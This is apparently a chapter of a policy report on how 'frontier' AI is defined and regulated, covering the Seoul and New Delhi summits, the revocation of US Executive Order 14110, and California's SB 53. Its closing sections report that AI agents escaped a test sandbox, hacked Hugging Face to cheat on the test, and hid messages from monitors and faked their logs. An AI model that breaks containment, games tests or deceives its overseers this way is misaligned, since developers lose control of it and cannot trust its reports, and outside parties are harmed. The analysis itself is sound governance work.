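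All seven international companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and the New Delhi announcement did not release them from those promises. "Frontier" therefore has two meanings for the same firms. In the Seoul commitments it refers to models that need special care, while in the New Delhi commitments it is closer to a term of praise.

Language testing has some bearing on severe risk, because people who want to misuse a model don't all write in English. In July, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cited the New Delhi pledge when calling for weapons and cyber tests in more languages. The Indian government, however, had presented the pledge as a way to make AI work well for more people, and the link to severe risk came from the Forum, an industry body.

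The New Delhi summit's own list of results, IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, has twelve entries, including documents on child safety, climate, skills and science. Only the entry for the company commitments has "frontier" in its title. Nidhi Singh writes in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the Carnegie Endowment, that by New Delhi the focus of the summit series had moved decisively to the spread of AI, its adoption and its effects on development.

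### Reactions, and the next summit

Unlike in Paris, the United States signed the governments' declaration in New Delhi. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, counts 88 countries and international organisations as signatories, including the US and China, while The Asia Group counts 89. The American attitude to global rules had not softened since Paris. In his speech at the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI and encouraged other countries to build on American technology. He could endorse the declaration without contradicting himself because it was non-binding and mostly about access, health care, education and voluntary cooperation.

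Nolan also notes that the US and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and that the signatories avoided the question of what to do about it, even though their text stresses equal access. Few developers elsewhere can compete at the frontier. The hosts had widened the agenda partly to benefit countries without frontier developers, but they did not deal with the concentration that leaves those countries dependent on a few foreign companies.

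Safety researchers were divided. "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign," the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan. He also told the news agency AFP that countries should turn voluntary agreements into binding law (*Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, was disappointed. He said people at the summit had discussed national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but only in the corridors, and that none of it reached the official outcome.

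Switzerland announced during the summit that it will host the next one, in Geneva in 2027. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) treated the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance as more important, arguing that it would determine whether the New Delhi principles become enforceable standards. Isabella Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House told TIME that full consensus on how to govern AI was "a far cry from reality". The companies' usage statistics are due by the Geneva summit, but the governments have set no new date for the thresholds they discussed at Seoul.

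## What ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked

On 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, President Trump returned to office and revoked Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023. This ended a requirement that companies training the largest AI models report their plans, security and safety tests to the US government. The requirement had applied to "dual-use foundation models", and the word "frontier" did not appear in the order. Trump therefore abolished a related category, but not the term "frontier" itself. Federal officials continued to use the term in 2025, mostly for models that they test with the developers' permission.

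### The dual-use foundation model

The definition is in section 3(k) of the order, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) reproduces. A dual-use foundation model is an AI model that meets all of these conditions:

- it is "trained on broad data" and "generally uses self-supervision"
- it "contains at least tens of billions of parameters"
- it is "applicable across a wide range of contexts"
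- it performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to do so, at tasks that seriously endanger the country's security, its economy, or public health or safety

The first three conditions describe a large foundation model, much as the Stanford group had in 2021. The last is a danger test close to the one Anderljung and colleagues had proposed three months earlier. Biden's examples of dangerous tasks were helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. He added radiological and nuclear weapons to the earlier list and left out mass disinformation.

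Safeguards did not take a model out of the category. A chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent still counted even if it had been trained to refuse. This matters most for models with public weights, because users can often remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning.

A company could not easily tell from this definition whether it had to report, so Biden told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions. Until the department did so, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the interim threshold was 10^23.

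In practice, developers had to report a general-purpose model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how dangerous it was. The lower threshold for biological models also covered specialised models that would not meet the definition's own requirement of wide applicability.

The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs take longer because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

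### What companies had to report

Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, how they protected the runs and the weights, and how their models performed in red-team tests. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

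The reporting duty did not restrict what a company could build or release. A developer that found its model could help make a biological weapon had to report the result to the government but could still release the model. The order also did not clearly require companies to run tests. Until the government had written testing guidance, they had to report only the results of tests they had already conducted on certain dangers, including biological weapons and self-replication.

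On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). Under the proposal, a company would email the department each quarter if it planned a training run above 10^26 operations within the next six months. Commerce would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its last such run, the company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report. The answers would have been confidential, so the public would not have seen them.

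The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that reporting would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

The proposed rule does not use the word "frontier" either, but Commerce used it in the title of its press release, preserved in a link on Longterm Wiki, which refers to reporting requirements for "frontier AI developers". Officials evidently treated the two terms as near-synonyms when talking to the public, which may be why people often describe the revocation as the end of federal frontier AI policy.

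### What stopped and what carried on

Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded 78 presidential orders and memoranda, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* calls this the most extensive set of revocations ever issued in a single order. The Federal Register text (2025) lists the AI order between orders on Covid vaccination for federal workers and sanctions in the West Bank. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but gives no reason related to AI.

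The proposed rulemaking and the duty to submit safety test results both halted the day the order was revoked, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commerce Department had stopped taking comments on its reporting rule in October 2024 but had not issued a final version.

Biden had also told Commerce to write rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The interim test for such models again included 10^26 operations. That instruction lapsed as well, but the national emergency behind it, declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity, remained in effect. Trump confirmed this in a March 2025 letter to Congress, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A president who wanted similar cloud rules would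 not need to declare a new emergency.

Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies rather than companies, and the agencies had carried out most of them before it was revoked. The law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) notes that the Biden administration said agencies had met their goals, apart from a few deadlines in 2025. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told IAPP that reports and guidelines produced under the order would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them.

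The US AI Safety Institute also carried on. Commerce had announced the institute two days after Biden signed the order, and the order does not mention it. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) describes the institute's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to get access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and did not depend on the reporting duty.

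### What Executive Order 14179 told agencies to review

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump's science, AI and national security advisers had to review every policy, rule or other action that agencies had taken under the revoked order, and identify any that conflicted with this aim or might hinder it. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and grant whatever exemptions they could until this was done.

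Work already completed under the order could therefore still be undone if officials judged it an obstacle to the new administration's policy. Trump specifically gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI, and the office replaced both in April 2025. The two memoranda had little to do with frontier models because they dealt with the government as a customer.

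The new order defines AI in general but has no category for the most powerful models. Its other main instruction was to write an action plan within 180 days. The order remains part of the basis for American policy. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order Trump signed that December, refers to it in the opening section.

### The federal texts that did say "frontier"

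The federal government's clearest definition of a frontier model is in the National Security Memorandum on AI, which Biden signed in October 2024 and Trump did not revoke on his first day. The memorandum, a directive to the agencies that deal with defence, intelligence and related matters, defines a frontier model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", as quoted in CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Performance means results on widely accepted public benchmarks, or on similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall capabilities.

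This definition is comparative, like the British one, and does not include danger or compute. It improves on the British wording by specifying how to make the comparison. The word "near" also allows for models slightly behind the leader. But the definition does not set how near a model must be, and public benchmarks stop being useful for this comparison once all the leading models score close to full marks.

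Biden used both categories in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He told the AI Safety Institute to test "frontier AI models" and to write guidance on the risks of "dual-use foundation models". If an agency concluded that a dual-use model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to inform the developer.

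The testing was voluntary. Within 180 days, the institute was to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". It would check whether the models could aid cyber attacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious actions on their own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The Energy Department was to test for nuclear and radiological risks, and the National Security Agency for cyber risks, using classified information.

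The memorandum's current status is uncertain. On his first day, Trump ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda, with recommendations due in 45 days. Because Biden had issued this one to fulfil an instruction in Executive Order 14110, the review under Executive Order 14179 could cover it too. In July 2026, AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) still listed it as enacted, while marking Executive Order 14110 as defunct. This is weak evidence, because the database may be out of date. Even if the memorandum is still in force, it gives most of its testing instructions to an institute whose name and mission have since changed.

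The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued a week before Biden left office in January 2025, was mainly meant to control which countries could buy advanced AI chips. It also reused the threshold from Biden's order, placing an export control on the weights of closed models (those whose weights are not published) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies above that threshold, which had to report what they were doing under the order, would have needed a licence under the rule to send the weights to many countries, for instance to run a model in a data centre in the Persian Gulf. Open-weight models were exempt because anyone can download them.

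Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, so the control on weights never took practical effect. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* reports that the department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries. NVIDIA, which sells most of the chips, had opposed the rule from the start. Commerce promised to replace it later.

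Biden also used "frontier" in one of his last orders, on building AI infrastructure, where "frontier AI data center" meant a site able to train a model that roughly matched the state of the art. The order survived the first round of revocations, according to Wiley's alert, but Trump revoked it in July 2025.

### What the new administration kept

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI's new tasks included guarding American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

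CAISI kept much of the AI Safety Institute's testing role. It remained the industry's main point of contact in government and continued to make voluntary agreements with developers. It would still lead unclassified tests for national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable" ones such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Biden's memorandum had given the institute the same three subjects, but had also asked for tests on system autonomy, discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, which Lutnick did not mention. CAISI also took on the newer task of examining foreign models for security flaws and hidden influence, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

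The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025 in response to the 180-day instruction. Most of the plan is about speeding up innovation, building data centres and exporting American technology, but one section calls for the government to be at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models. The plan warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyber attacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI is to evaluate frontier systems for these risks with their developers, and agencies are to recruit leading AI researchers and keep the tests up to date.

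The plan doesn't define "frontier" or set a compute threshold. It has little need for either because the evaluations are voluntary, and CAISI can test any model it thinks worth testing if the developer agrees.

| Federal text | Models it picks out | Consequence for developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Dual-use foundation models; 10^26 operations as the interim trigger | Reports to Commerce | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
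| Commerce's proposed rule (2024) | Any model whose training exceeds 10^26 operations | Quarterly reports | Halted in January 2025, before a final version |
| National Security Memorandum (2024) | Frontier models, by benchmark performance | An offer of voluntary testing | Apparently still in force |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Closed models above 10^26 operations | Licences to export weights | Commerce announced its rescission in May 2025 |
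| AI Action Plan (2025) | Frontier models, without a definition | An offer of voluntary testing | Trump administration policy |

### Whether the reporting duty was worth keeping

The Republican platform of 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order because it "hinders AI Innovation", and the Action Plan says the order foreshadowed an "onerous regulatory regime". By Commerce's own figures, the reporting duty required a trivial amount of staff time from a handful of very rich companies. The more serious worry was what might follow, since a government that knows about every large training run is well placed to start licensing them. A company might reasonably object to reporting as a first step, even if it took little work.

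Critics also doubted that compute was the right thing to measure. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. This objection gained some support on the day Trump revoked the order, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. By the company's published figures, training R1's base model took about 3 x 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Biden's rule would not have covered such a model even if an American company had built it. But the order required Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly, so this is a better argument for changing the threshold than for ending the reports.

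R1 also strengthened the argument from competition with China, whose companies had no equivalent duty to report to Washington. But a quarterly email seems unlikely to slow a company down. Commerce had even defended its rule on grounds of competitiveness. It argued that defence contractors would need to build these models into their products, so the government had to know which models existed, how reliable they were and whether foreign hackers could tamper with them. The complaint about competitiveness has more force against the Diffusion Rule, which would have limited what American companies could sell abroad.

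The main argument against the revocation is that the government lost its means of tracking the largest training runs just as they began to matter. In 2024, the reporting threshold was above nearly every model in use. The biggest runs probably passed it in 2025, after the reporting requirement had ended. Commerce had said that reporting would help it keep pace with AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Proposes Reporting Requirement for AI Model Developers*, and that help would have begun in 2025.

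Voluntary testing replaces part of what the government lost. When a developer cooperates, the government may even learn more about a model's dangers, because CAISI's staff can test the model themselves instead of reading the company's account of its own tests. Voluntary testing is much less useful for learning about a company's planned training runs or how well it protects its weights, and a developer that declines to cooperate does not have to reveal anything.

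Experts disagreed at the time about how much would change. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science official, expected the revocation to embolden companies to pause their safety measures. He told IAPP that the country was "in the middle of a live experiment" on whether voluntary governance works. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution thought less would change than it seemed, since much of Biden's order resembled Trump's first-term orders on AI. He also did not expect the new administration to want advanced models in the hands of hostile states. State legislators in California and New York soon wrote the figure of 10^26 operations into law. Trump returned to the subject in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that some of its tasks are similar to those in the order he had revoked.

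## California's SB 53 and its definition of a frontier model

On 29 September 2025, eight months after President Trump ended the federal reporting requirement, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It was the first American state law written for frontier AI, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure Biden used in his order. A company that trains such a model must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents to the state. A company that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework.

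### From the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had written a stricter bill the year before, SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Its title already used the word "frontier", but its duties applied to "covered models", a category that also started at 10^26 operations. According to Lawfare, the bill would have required developers to hire outside auditors and build in a "kill switch" to shut a model down, and would have made them liable for catastrophic harm.

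OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by Mission Local, reports that eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024. He shared the aim of preventing catastrophes, but he thought the bill would restrict all uses of a frontier model equally and did not suit the pace of technological change. He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. He also objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same limitation.

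After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers and policy experts to recommend a different approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Companies would design their own safety practices because they know the most about their own models. In return, they would disclose evidence that the state and independent experts could check.

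The working group considered risks other than catastrophes. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, lists malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects such as job losses and monopolies. Wiener adopted the group's ideas on transparency but left the wider effects out of his bill.

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan a public computing cluster. On 9 July, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure Based on Recommendations*, Wiener announced that it would also require the largest developers to disclose how they manage risk. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the official digest of each version, and these show that the bill's requirements did not use the word "frontier" until the amendments of 5 September. Those amendments changed "large developers" to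 "large frontier developers", and the "safety and security protocol" they would have to publish to a "frontier AI framework".

The September amendments also replaced a protocol that had to describe a company's testing procedures "in specific detail" with a framework that only has to describe how the company "approaches" a list of subjects. Legislators had already dropped a requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2030. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The analysis called the result "a very light-touch approach".

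A few changes instead added requirements. Large developers now had to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and the rules on incident reports and whistleblowers now covered smaller developers of frontier models. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

### The definitions

In the signed text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), each definition builds on earlier ones.

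A **foundation model** is an AI model that learned from broad data, has "generality of output" as a design goal, and can take on many different tasks with some adaptation. This definition is close to Stanford's from 2021 and also excludes narrow models.

SB 53 defines a **frontier model** as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other material modification by the developer. If a company uses 8 x 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 x 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 x 10^26, so the result is a frontier model even though neither stage passes the threshold alone.

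A **frontier developer** is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or started to train one, and has used or "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Because intention counts, duties can begin before training ends. The definition also seems to exclude companies that build on other developers' models. A start-up that downloads an open model trained with 2 x 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for legal work has used only a tiny fraction of that computing power itself, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer.

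A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, so a small frontier developer owned by a big retailer would count as large.

A **catastrophic risk** is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

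- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The wording about oversight narrows the definition. It covers the risk that a model attacks a power grid on its own and causes $2 billion in damage, but probably not the risk that a criminal directs the model through the same attack step by step, because a human would be supervising. But for weapons, helping a person is enough. The definition excludes information publicly available in a similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving the model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's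 share price does not count as property damage.

A **critical safety incident** is any of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour

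Deception is the only item on this list that a developer may have to report before anyone is harmed. The theft of a frontier model's weights, even by a foreign intelligence service, would not by itself be a critical safety incident.

These definitions combine two of the measures that competed in 2023. Compute determines which companies have duties, and danger determines what they have to write about and report. A company with an enormous model therefore has to publish even if the model is harmless, while a company whose model is below 10^26 operations has no duties even if the model is dangerous. In the findings at the start of the Act, the legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state might then need another law.

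### What each developer has to do

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Additional duties of a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, by the day of release | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, contact details | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, and of the role of outside evaluators |
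| Frontier AI framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly; publish material changes with reasons within 30 days |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| Risks from internal use of models | None | Summaries to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
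| Honesty | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same for statements about following its framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging contracts; notice of rights | An anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the employee |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Ordinary incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, while the 24-hour warnings go to the police or public safety authority appropriate to the emergency. A developer can publish the transparency report as part of a model card. It can also redact trade secrets or security details from published documents if it explains the redactions.

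The civil penalty in the last row of the table applies only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can seek it. A smaller company that trains a frontier model and fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the Act sets no fine for it. CalMatters (2025) reported critics' complaint that the law "only targets companies that make $500 million in annual revenue". The complaint is correct about the framework and the fines, but smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts.

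The strongest whistleblower protections also cover only a limited group. A "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they show that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer without this responsibility who discovers the same danger doesn't get these protections, although California's general whistleblower law still applies. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility this way.

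### From a Seoul promise to a legal duty

The frontier AI framework required by SB 53 closely resembles the document that companies promised at Seoul. The Legislature acknowledges in its findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. For those developers, the Act mainly changed the frameworks' legal standing. A large frontier developer must now "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, and the state can fine a developer that fails to follow its own framework.

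The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, responds when a model reaches one, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights, and manages the risk of a model escaping oversight inside the company. But the developer decides what to write about each subject. One company could set its biological threshold at helping an undergraduate make a known virus, and another at helping a professional laboratory design a new one. Each would comply with the Act as long as it kept to its own threshold.

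The Act requires less than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because it does not make a developer hold back a model whose risks exceed the developer's thresholds. A developer must explain how it reviews its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", but it can still deploy the model. The Attorney General can enforce a promise to stop if the developer's framework contains one, but the developer can leave that promise out, or remove it later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

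This gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the framework vague. A company that promises "appropriate safeguards" commits itself to very little, and would be much harder to sue than one that promises to halt a release if a model passes a named test, because an outsider can check whether the second promise was kept.

Supporters of the Act argue that legislators did not know enough to write good thresholds themselves. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while late ones leave the public exposed. They see the Act as a way to gather evidence for better laws later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank AEI, also supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules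 can. The Carnegie report is not entirely independent, since Cuéllar, one of its writers, had helped lead the working group and has since joined Anthropic, and another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

Critics reply that the Act does little to verify compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether a company follows its framework. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* is more sympathetic, but raises the concern that the summaries of internal risk will become mere paperwork unless the state analyses them and shares what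 it learns.

The criticism about verification seems right. The state receives summaries that companies write about their own assessments, and the Act does not let inspectors verify them. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to build its capacity to evaluate models.

### How the definitions can change

The Act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend to the Legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The stated goal is for "frontier model" to cover foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This standard is comparative, like the British definition of 2023. The 10^26 threshold is therefore a proxy for closeness to the frontier, and the department is supposed to recommend a change when the proxy stops working.

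The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply to it, whether the test is simple, and whether someone other than the developer can check the answer. It must also take account of thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and adopt a federal definition where that fits the Act's purposes. These aims can conflict. For example, a developer can calculate compute in advance, but outsiders cannot easily check it.

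According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change these definitions by regulation. In the final version, the department can only recommend changes. Any change requires the Legislature to pass a new bill and the governor to sign it, so one recommended at the start of 2027 would normally take effect no earlier than January 2028. The Reason Foundation, which expects a fixed threshold to become outdated, questions whether the department can persuade legislators.

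The mandatory review does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The Legislature can amend them at any time, but no agency is required to assess each year whether they still make sense. The definition of a critical safety incident caused the most trouble in the law's first year.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had violated the law came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its risk levels and safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project claimed this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety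 research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the wording in its framework was "ambiguous", and that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model had both a high cyber rating and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It believed the model lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, but said it had no definitive way to measure this.

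Midas was not persuaded. It pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently, and argued that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before a release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

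The case shows a difficulty in making companies follow rules they write themselves. The Act has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. It excuses false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but not failures to follow the framework, so an honest misreading might still be a violation. OpenAI's explanation of its rule may also have amounted to a material change, in which case the company had 30 days to publish the modified framework and its reasons for the change. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

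### Incident reports and the Hugging Face attack

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) at first published only interim contact details for reporting incidents, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers. The office now has an online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as open to both developers and the public. The Mondaq guide also advised companies to decide what it means to "discover" an incident, since the 15-day deadline runs from discovery and the Act does not define the word.

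Outsiders cannot tell how much anyone uses the reporting system, because incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

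The hearing was about a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents, models that act towards a goal without step-by-step instructions. In July, during an internal test of their hacking skills, the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on the test. About 700 agents took part. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

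Most of the definition clearly did not apply, since nobody had reported injuries or anything close to $1 billion in damage. It is less clear whether the clause on deception applied. METR, one of the outside investigators, found that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That looks like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The clause exempts only tests designed to elicit deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. The state could still argue that the behaviour did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, although an AI system breaking into another company unprompted is strong evidence of at least some increase. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, but the office did not change its position afterwards. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not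 intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Mission Local found that SB 53 also did not cover later disclosures that Anthropic and Meta agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or an earlier case in which OpenAI agents took over a German website.

The public learned about the Hugging Face attack only from OpenAI and from investigators to whom it chose to give access. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected something irregular as early as May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded, and SB 53 did not entitle anyone to request more information.

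Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, which is plausible because the vetoed bill would have required reports when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of severe harm, even if no one had been injured. The bill also required annual audits, and auditors might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's testing environment, though they could easily have missed the flaw the agents exploited. Newsom's office answered that he had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets, and Khanna argued for federal regulation instead.

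### Calls to strengthen the Act, and the first lawsuit

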